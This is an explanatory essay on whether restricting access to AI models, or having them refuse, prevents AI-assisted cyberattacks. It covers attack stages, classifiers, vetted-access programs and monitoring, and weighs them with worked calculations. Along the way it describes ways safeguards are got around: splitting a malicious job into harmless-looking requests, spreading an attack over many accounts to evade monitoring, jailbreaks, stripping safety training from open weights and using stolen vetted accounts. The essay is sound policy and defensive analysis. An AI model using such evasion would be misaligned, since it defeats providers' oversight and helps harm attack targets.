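# Can restricting access to AI models, or having them refuse, prevent AI-assisted attacks?

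## How AI-assisted attacks work and where they can be stopped

In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to plan or carry out part of the work. Most of the known cases are cyberattacks, in which someone breaks into a computer network to steal data, extort money or spy. AI companies and governments use two main measures to try to keep attackers from getting this help. Access restriction limits who may use a model, for example through a program for vetted users, a regional block or a decision not to release the model at all. Refusal means that a model doesn't help with a request, either because its developer trained it to decline or because a filter stopped the exchange. Neither measure makes the target harder to attack, and an attacker who is blocked or refused can often switch to another model. So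 it isn't obvious how many attacks these measures prevent, or whether the same effort would prevent more if it went into protecting the targets.

### Advisers and operators

In the simplest case, an attacker asks a chatbot for help and then carries out the break-in by hand. The chatbot might explain how a software flaw works, fix a script that crashes, or translate a fraudulent email into good French. According to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026), attacks worked roughly this way in 2024, with AI speeding up parts of the work and people doing the rest.

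An agent framework is software that connects a model to tools and memory so that the model can carry out many steps by itself. The attacker sets a goal, the model proposes a command, the framework runs it and returns the output, and the model picks the next command, sometimes thousands of times. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of misuse at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes between using a model for advice and having it carry out an attack autonomously. Its main example is a 2025 spying campaign whose organizers connected ordinary open-source hacking tools to Claude's coding agent. The campaign used 30 distinct techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk, but was dangerous because of how the framework combined them.

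Until recently, people made the important decisions in AI-assisted attacks. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027 (*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*). In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had run from start to finish (*International AI Safety Report*). In November 2026, Otto reported that Google had found one (*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

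### What a model contributes at each stage

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The best-known scheme, from the defense company Lockheed Martin, has seven. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) matched real cases to these stages, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What attackers have asked models for |
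|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what software the target runs, who works there and which known flaws might apply | Research on published flaws, the target's infrastructure and its staff |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious program or the cover story | Help with scripts, encryption for existing malware, fake company profiles |
| Delivery | Gets the program or the lure to the victim, often by email | More persuasive messages for business email fraud |
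| Exploitation | Uses a flaw or a stolen password to get in | Research on particular flaws, ways into a mail server, analysis of the target's security software |
| Installation | Makes the foothold last | Ways to install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing |
| Command and control | Steers the captured machines from outside | Commands for managing a company's user directory, code for reading logs remotely |
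| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | Searches for sensitive papers in large document stores, automated copying of mailboxes |

A system administrator might make many of these requests in routine work, which is a large part of why refusal is difficult.

Attackers use models more at some stages of an attack than at others. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 accounts had the highest average risk score of any group, 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall. Between the first and second halves of the year, tool-building became less common and requests that imply the attacker was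 already inside a network became more common. The sample includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and who left enough evidence to classify.

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, so it matters which stage a model helps with. Help with an easy stage saves some time, but help with a hard one, which Rodriguez and colleagues call a bottleneck, can decide whether the attack happens at all. Their example is the search for a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet fixed), which can take an expert months. They also distinguish capability uplift, where a model lets people mount attacks that were beyond them, from throughput uplift, where it lets them mount more attacks, faster. In early 2025 they saw mainly throughput uplift, and a year and a half later NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) still emphasized speed, scale and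 efficiency. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the 2025 finding is a poor guide to what the strongest models could add today.

### Four points of defense

Defenders can try to keep capable models away from attackers, have models refuse to help with attacks, limit what attackers can tell a model about the target, or make the target harder to break.

Control over *access* depends on how a company distributes its model. A closed model runs only on its provider's service, so the provider can check who its customers are, watch what they do and close their accounts. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and change, and that no one can recall. Attackers who use one can work offline and, as Bengio and colleagues note, outside anyone's oversight. They also describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to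 get fresh code that antivirus programs won't recognize. The provider can easily disable such malware by suspending the account behind it. Malware with a built-in model would avoid this weakness, but capable models were still too large to build in. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the case for restriction depends heavily on how long that delay lasts.

*Refusal* works one request at a time. Besides training the model to refuse, a provider can add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges harmful. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers block ransomware development and mass data theft outright, while riskier dual-use requests, which could come from defenders or attackers, go through a program for verified defenders. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a piece of code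 may intend to fix them or to exploit them, and the code looks the same either way. A strict classifier therefore also blocks people who would have fixed the flaws.

The attacker's *context* is the information about a target that the attacker can give a model: source code, descriptions of flaws, passwords, and the results of earlier attempts. Models do better with more of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results obtained with source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see. Some context is public because vendors can hardly stop publishing security fixes. The automated system in Otto's report compared widely used programs before and after each fix, inferred the flaw from the difference, and attacked systems whose owners hadn't yet installed the fix. An organization can still keep its network diagrams and passwords private.

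*Hardening* means making a system harder to attack by patching it, removing unnecessary internet-facing services, limiting what each account may do, and monitoring. It works against attackers using any AI model or none. Patching does nothing against a zero-day, though tight permissions and good monitoring may still contain the damage. In their safety policies, AI companies take into account how well defended the target is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, lists the levels of ability at which each member promises extra precautions. One of Meta's thresholds is the ability to automatically take over a fully patched corporate network that requires a second proof of identity at login. A model well below that level could still get into a neglected network.

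The AI provider, or a government that pressures it, mostly controls access and refusal, while the target's owner and the developers of its software control context and hardening.

### Uplift, substitution and kinds of attacker

Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can work with AI than with the next best means. Uplift studies, as Bengio and colleagues define them, compare people who have an AI model with people who have some baseline, such as an internet connection. That is a sensible way to find out whether AI matters, but it is the wrong comparison for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, because an attacker who loses that model switches to another model or tool rather than going back to a search engine. This is called substitution. Amazon's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, comes closer to the right baseline because it counts only uplift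 "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

How good the substitute is depends on the attacker. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* sorted attackers into three groups, which are used here with slightly simplified names. A *novice* has little skill or money and takes whatever opportunity turns up. A *skilled criminal* knows how to hack but has a limited budget; NCSC also includes less capable states and the companies that sell to them in this group. A *state group* has expertise in both AI and hacking, and ample resources.

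NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running malware) and nothing in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The second prediction now looks wrong. Guru and colleagues saw a growing number of low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude for live operations inside networks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a narrowing gap between average and elite operators, and says more people can now carry out attacks that were already possible. Criminals have also adopted agent frameworks, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated case.

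Restrictions should hinder novices most, since they are the least able to run an open-weight model well or get past a closed model's refusals, but novices can also buy tools from more skilled attackers. In its 2025 assessment, NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would work on getting around the safeguards of available models and sell the resulting tools as a service. It expected only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and most other groups to reuse commercial and open models. Closing an account would do little to stop a state group that can build its own model. Company policies focus mostly on unskilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they generally have no thresholds for state-type groups, which could do the greatest harm.

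### A basic calculation

These pieces fit into one line of arithmetic:

*attacks prevented by a restriction = attempts × share relying on the restricted model × (success rate with it − success rate with the next best model)*

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year. In 400 of them, they rely on a strong model that its provider could restrict, and 10% of those attempts succeed. In the other 600, they use other models, and 6% succeed. That makes 40 + 36 = 76 successful attacks.

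Now the provider restricts the strong model, and everyone who used it switches. Their success rate falls from 10% to 6%, so the restriction prevents 400 × 0.04 = 16 attacks and 60 still succeed. If the provider instead does nothing and the targets' owners harden them enough to halve every success rate, 38 attacks succeed.

| Invented scenario | No measure | Restriction only | Hardening only | Both |
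|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models succeed 6% of the time | 76 | 60 | 38 | 30 |
| Other models catch up and succeed 10% of the time | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the bottom row restriction prevents nothing, because the term in brackets is zero. Hardening still halves the total.

All the numbers in the table are invented, including the halving of success rates, so it doesn't prove that hardening prevents more attacks than restriction. If hardening cut success rates by less than about a fifth, it would prevent fewer attacks than the restriction does in the top row. The restriction may also prevent more or fewer attacks than the table shows. If the 400 attempts came from novices whose next best means succeeded only 1% of the time, it would prevent 36 attacks instead of 16. If half of the users got around it with stolen accounts, it would prevent 8. The same formula applies to refusal, with the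 number of attacks prevented reduced by the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

The calculation also leaves out factors that would change the result, some upward and some downward. One is deterrence. The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but some people will give up when they lose their preferred tool, and others will make fewer attempts. If the 400 attempts fell to 200 with the slower substitute, 12 would succeed instead of 40, and the restriction would prevent 28 attacks. Throughput uplift affects the number of attempts, and for attackers who work by volume it could matter more than the success rate.

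An attacker who switches to an open-weight model also escapes the provider's monitoring. Anthropic could study those 832 accounts because their owners were using a closed model, and it shares what it learns with partners in government and industry. Restricting access might therefore prevent some attacks but make others harder to detect. A provider that instead lets a suspect continue for a while under monitoring might learn enough to stop a whole campaign.

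The formula also leaves out severity, so a defaced website and a paralyzed hospital each count as one attack. If the strongest models help attackers most against well-defended targets, the 16 attacks that restriction prevents could do more harm than the 38 that hardening prevents, many of which might be minor.

Finally, the formula leaves out the drawbacks of each measure. Restriction keeps defenders from using a good tool. Hardening takes money and staff time, and every system owner has to do it separately, whereas a provider can change its rules once for all its users. NCSC expected a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. Attackers can choose the systems that fall behind, so it is optimistic to assume that every success rate would be halved.

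## The case for stopping misuse at the provider

People who want to stop misuse at the provider make four main arguments. If a company holds back a strong model, defenders get some months to find and patch flaws before a model with the same abilities is open to anyone. Safeguards on a public model stop casual attackers by making misuse harder. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, correct mistakes and withdraw it. And nobody can take back a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) once they are public.

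### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The arguments about hosting and about weights were made before language models were much use to hackers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and share and a tool that does work for whoever runs it. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

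Stopping misuse at the provider requires two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. A developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses could strip medical texts from its training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from altering the model or building their own version. Without these, use controls don't last, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

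Shevlane doubts that a developer can share the know-how for running a system and hold back only the dangerous part, because users will either know too little to run the system at all or know enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. People who wanted the full chatbot could find substitute code online, and without that code the chatbot couldn't produce replies.

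### When a restriction is worth its cost

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when it makes sense to restrict an ability rather than deal with the harm later. They first concede that societies mostly punish crimes and limit the damage after the fact, with good reason, since by then it is clearer what someone was trying to do. A provider has to decide when it sees only the request, so restrictions on abilities are blunt, and almost all of them also hinder good uses.

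To weigh the two effects, Anderljung and Hazell propose a ratio, which in plain words is:

*harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught good use)*

The restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one malicious request for every 10,000 good ones, and that it does 1,000 times as much harm as a good request does good. The first two brackets multiply to 0.1. A filter that catches 90% of malicious requests and 3% of good ones contributes a factor of 30. If everyone it catches fails to get what they wanted, the last bracket is 1 and the result is 3, so the filter does three times as much good as harm.

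If blocked attackers switch to another model and still get 80% of what they wanted, the last bracket falls to 0.2 and the result to 0.6, so the same filter now does more harm than good. The provider can recover some of the loss by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. If good users then lose only a quarter of the benefit instead of all of it, the result rises to 2.4. The filter is equally accurate in all three cases.

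Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions are warranted where later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high, and the provider has a targeted way to intervene. Cyberattacks can do great harm, but they fit the first condition less well because defenders can patch, and Anderljung and Hazell note that defenders can use the same AI abilities to find and fix flaws. Targeting is the hardest condition to meet. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at what a user does over many requests and checking who the user is. Much of what providers did in 2026 follows that advice.

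### Time to patch: Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to organizations in a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix software flaws. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

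Anthropic restricted access to the model as a stopgap, to gain lead time over attackers. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, and attackers with the same tool could have found them too. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also admitted that it did not have safeguards strong enough to open such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

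Other people suspected marketing, since a company benefits when people think its product is dangerously powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful outside check. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits (programs that use a known flaw to break in). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

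The evidence that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws was much weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations ran 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out that older models would have found the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited open-source tool whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage in searching seems to have been that it wasted less of people's time, because a model that can write a working exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real.

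This evidence supports keeping the model from attackers more than it supports the idea that defenders needed this particular model, because there was a clear jump in exploit writing, the step that turns a known flaw into a break-in. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities were widely available, system owners would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company was then adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. Checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and getting fixes written now took longer than finding them.

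The lead-time argument holds only if no comparable model becomes available without safeguards while the defenders work. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on one simulated network attack within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, but OpenAI kept strict guardrails on its public version, so this result alone didn't end the defenders' head start. The partners also have to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise find, and prevent attackers from using the partners' access.

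Above all, organizations have to install the fixes. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so the discovery of many flaws could leave organizations that patch late worse off, unless attackers still lack a model that quickly turns patches into exploits. Information also has to reach organizations outside Glasswing. The project's rules at first limited what partners could tell outsiders, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened them in May, amid complaints from lawmakers and others that smaller organizations were at a disadvantage.

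### Vetting the users

OpenAI chose to give many more people access and to verify them individually. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April began expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective tests such as identity checks, automated as far as possible.

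OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how approval changes what a model will do. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a script that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For an approved defender, it writes the exploit and a dummy server to test it on. In the second, the user asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the approved defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under closer supervision, goes ahead.

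By late 2026 OpenAI had renamed the program Daybreak and split it into two tiers, and Anthropic had built a similar program with three. The table is based on OpenAI's published rules for users and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Open to | Meant for | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work such as analyzing malware and testing patches | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
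| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, exploit writing | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, exploit writing | Evidence of past security work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
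| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |

Approved users still face limits. OpenAI's users get fewer refusals only when they turn the program on for a request, and only on systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that Google's Fairwind program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

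Many of the rules address stolen accounts and misplaced trust more than dishonest applicants. An attacker who takes over a vetted account gets all the access that vetting was meant to restrict. OpenAI therefore disables password login for individual members, and Anthropic makes organizations replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons to reject an applicant whose identity isn't in doubt. For example, a government might be able to compel the organization to hand over its access, or the organization might mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers who could put the model to other uses.

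Mistakes in vetting now matter more than they did in the spring. GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than the public model but hardly more capable. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, outperforms the company's general model on most cyber tasks. According to Shao, researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI first gave it to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers.

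Providers can also help defenders without trusting them with direct access to a model. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to get their code scanned by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches and can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior comes from direct access, where someone can steer the model toward an attack. This takes Shevlane's idea a step further, since customers don't operate the model themselves. The provider still needs some way to check that customers own the code they submit, because a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker.

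### Friction on a public model

Most people will never apply to such a program, so a company that wants to sell them its best model has to rely on safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The innermost layer is refusal training. OpenAI says it has included training specific to cyberattacks since GPT-5.2. This layer's weakness is that the attacker is talking to the same model that decides whether to refuse. People have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

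Classifiers add a check that is separate from the main model, so a story that gets the model to comply doesn't automatically get past them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that screen for exploit writing and other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and movement from one machine to the next. They also screen for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. In Shevlane's terms, screening for distillation is a control on reproduction, since a good enough copy would have the model's abilities without its safeguards.

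When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement. Customers can also choose an outright refusal, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Rerouting reduces the harm from a false alarm, as in the third version of the invented example above, so the provider can use a stricter classifier. Anthropic set its classifiers strictly enough to reroute most questions about biology and chemistry, and told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some harmless requests at first. By its early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no rerouting, but that is an average across all users, and the classifiers would flag security professionals' work far more often.

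Even with these layers, Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, which make a model behave as though it had no safeguards. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours before the launch, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop it before anyone uses it at scale.

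Friction of this kind should work best on novices, as long as they can't easily run an unguarded model that is nearly as good. If someone more skilled sells them a jailbreak, the provider has to notice and block it faster than the seller can find customers. Against a state group, friction mostly gives more time for detection.

### Watching, correcting and withdrawing

An attacker can often split a job into requests that each look innocent. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and searches it for attacks spread over many requests. Anderljung and Hazell had recommended a similar approach for phishing, where a single malicious email may read just like marketing.

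A classifier that misses most of an attacker's requests can still help a provider catch the attacker if the provider looks at many requests from the same account. As an example with invented numbers, an attack might take 200 requests, of which the classifier flags each with a 2% chance, while it mistakenly flags 0.1% of an ordinary programmer's requests. If the flags are independent and the provider investigates any account with three or more flags in 200 requests, it will investigate about 76% of the attackers and about one programmer in 900.

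Attackers can respond by using more accounts. If the same attack is spread over ten accounts with 20 requests each, it has only about a 7% chance of triggering an investigation. Monitoring therefore has to include identity checks, payment records and anything else that makes accounts hard to get or easy to link. It also has to include vetting, because a legitimate penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) will be flagged as quickly as a criminal.

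The provider can then close the account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. The banned attacker may go to a competitor, so a ban works better when the provider shares what it has learned with other companies and the authorities. Anderljung and Hazell point out that logs could also help the police stop an attack that is being prepared or trace the attacker afterwards.

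A provider can monitor only the use it can see, and some customers pay for arrangements under which it stores none of their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models in such cases and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why. Anthropic requires people in its verification program to let it keep their data, though some organizations are exempt. Someone also has to review flagged activity, and according to Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock service didn't yet support human review in October, so most customers there couldn't join the program.

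Hosting also lets a company restrict a model differently after release. It can narrow a classifier that blocks too much, close a jailbreak for all users at once, or take the model offline. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after launch because the US government ordered it to. Fortune (2026) later reported that officials had allowed some trusted partners to regain access. Such changes can prevent attacks only if the company notices the problem before much harm is done and is willing to act against paying customers.

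A developer can do none of this once it has released a model's weights. The case against releasing them is strongest where nobody can predict what a model will eventually be able to do. Shevlane notes that the effects of a technology depend partly on other technologies that arrive later. Agent frameworks are an example. OpenAI reported that people were getting increasingly strong hacking performance from existing models by building better software around them and letting them compute for longer. A model that looked harmless in tests at release may become dangerous later, and if its weights are public, the developer can't do anything about it. A company that was too cautious can still publish the weights later.

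This asymmetry is a good reason to wait only if waiting keeps the ability scarce. It does so only if the developer prevents theft of the weights and copying of the model's answers, and no other developer releases an equally good model in the meantime. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital is hacked through a flaw that its own staff could have found with the withheld model, publishing the weights a year later doesn't undo the attack.

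## The case for wide access and stronger targets

Critics of these measures make two separate claims. The first is that restricting models hurts defenders more than attackers. The second is that attacks mostly succeed through ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, so effort should go into protecting targets whatever happens to the models. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A bank might harden its own network and still want the strongest models kept from criminals. Someone who has given up on getting small firms to patch might still want those models open to all, so that volunteers can fix the software the firms use.

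### Why restriction might favor attackers

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues for wide access. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the outcome depends on who puts it to work faster. Saxe expects that to be defenders, because there are far more of them and they have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it before release. Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants without it.

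Restricting access would give up this advantage and gain little. Saxe says open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and notes that attackers can strip out their safety training and train them further for hacking. Attackers are also unlikely to rely on closed models, because the provider's staff can watch and block them. Saxe therefore wants closed models with strong hacking abilities to be widely available, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse.

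Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe concedes that attackers could use these models unobserved, but argues that otherwise much of the democratic world will run Chinese models with permission to execute commands on its servers. This argument is about who controls the world's software and doesn't address how to prevent attacks.

The premises about attacks are only partly sound. Computing power helps defenders find flaws, but in Project Glasswing, checking and fixing the flaws soon took longer than finding them. Skilled teams may already be able to break into any target, but they can't attack every target at once, and a model that does part of the work could let the same team attack many more.

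The premise that attackers avoid monitored models is too strong, since the owners of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned were using one. To the extent that attackers do avoid them, monitoring is part of the reason. This is consistent with Saxe's proposal, which keeps the monitoring, but not with the idea that providers can do nothing useful.

Saxe also argued in July 2026 that the predicted crisis hadn't happened and that attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing tactics. In November 2026, Otto reported that Google had found a fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers. That makes Saxe's point less reassuring, though a single attack doesn't amount to a crisis. The lack of a crisis is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had kept its strongest model from the public for part of that time, and supporters of restriction could say that this prevented worse attacks.

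Much of the disagreement is about how easily each side can replace a model it loses.

| | Defenders have a good substitute | Defenders have no good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have a good substitute** | Restriction changes little | Restriction helps attackers |
| **Attackers have no good substitute** | Restriction helps defenders | The result depends on who loses more |

Saxe's argument holds only in the top right cell. Attackers may be able to switch more easily than defenders, because they can use stolen accounts and modified models, while a company's security team may have to follow rules about which software it runs and where it sends its code. But defenders can apply for verified access, which a criminal would have to lie to get.

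Some security specialists think defenders also have good substitutes for the strongest models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* quotes Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, who said that companies without access to Mythos found plenty of flaws with ordinary models. Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Aisle sells this kind of search, and Venables is a partner at an investment firm, so neither is neutral. If they are right, defenders lose little without the strongest model. Attackers may lose little as well, since they can use the same ordinary models.

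### Hacking agents for defenders, and users who go elsewhere

Two position papers from 2026 also criticize reliance on restriction, but both support keeping some controls. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes which attacks are profitable. Sophisticated attacks used to require scarce experts, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. With AI agents, each attempt is so cheap that criminals can profit even if many attempts fail.

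Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful break-in earns $10,000. If each attempt takes $2,000 of an expert's time, more than 20% of attempts have to succeed to make a profit. If an agent can make each attempt for $20, that threshold falls to 0.2%. Small and badly maintained systems that weren't worth an expert's time then become worth attacking.

Zhuo and colleagues think current safeguards can't stop AI-assisted attacks. Attackers can split a malicious request into harmless-looking parts, or remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Zhuo and colleagues also point out that a model trained without malicious code can still reason about software in general. They therefore argue that defenders should build agents that can attack, and use them to find weaknesses criminals could exploit.

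Zhuo and colleagues want developers to test each agent's abilities, use the results to decide who may run it, and confine it to audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks cut off from the internet. Developers would turn what the agents find into patches, tests and separate agents that can only defend. This is not open release, and it has more in common with Glasswing than with Saxe's wide access. Zhuo and colleagues also assume an attacker who has state-of-the-art agents from the start. They give good reasons to prepare for such an attacker, but because they start from that assumption, they can't show that restriction fails to keep those agents scarce for a while. They also cite work suggesting that agents will help attackers more than defenders, the opposite of what Saxe expects.

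In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restriction can push people from auditable channels into unmonitored ones, such as unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware. Gomes points to a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people getting around rules, but they don't show what attackers do when they lose access to a model, or whether their next model works as well.

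Gomes expects less displacement if people who lose access get a supervised alternative, such as subsidized use of a monitored cloud service. The objection therefore applies more to a blanket ban than to a program that vets users. Gomes would rather distribute weights widely and build the controls into chips that can prove what they are running. That would still be a restriction, and older chips without the feature would remain in use.

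### The June 2026 order

The US government issued an order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

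The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then, in the early evening, put both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for all customers that night.

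The letter didn't explain the threat in detail, but officials gave reporters some reasons. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one official said that other models didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials.

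Distrust between the government and Anthropic also predated the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts named the firm as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting over military use of Claude, and CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

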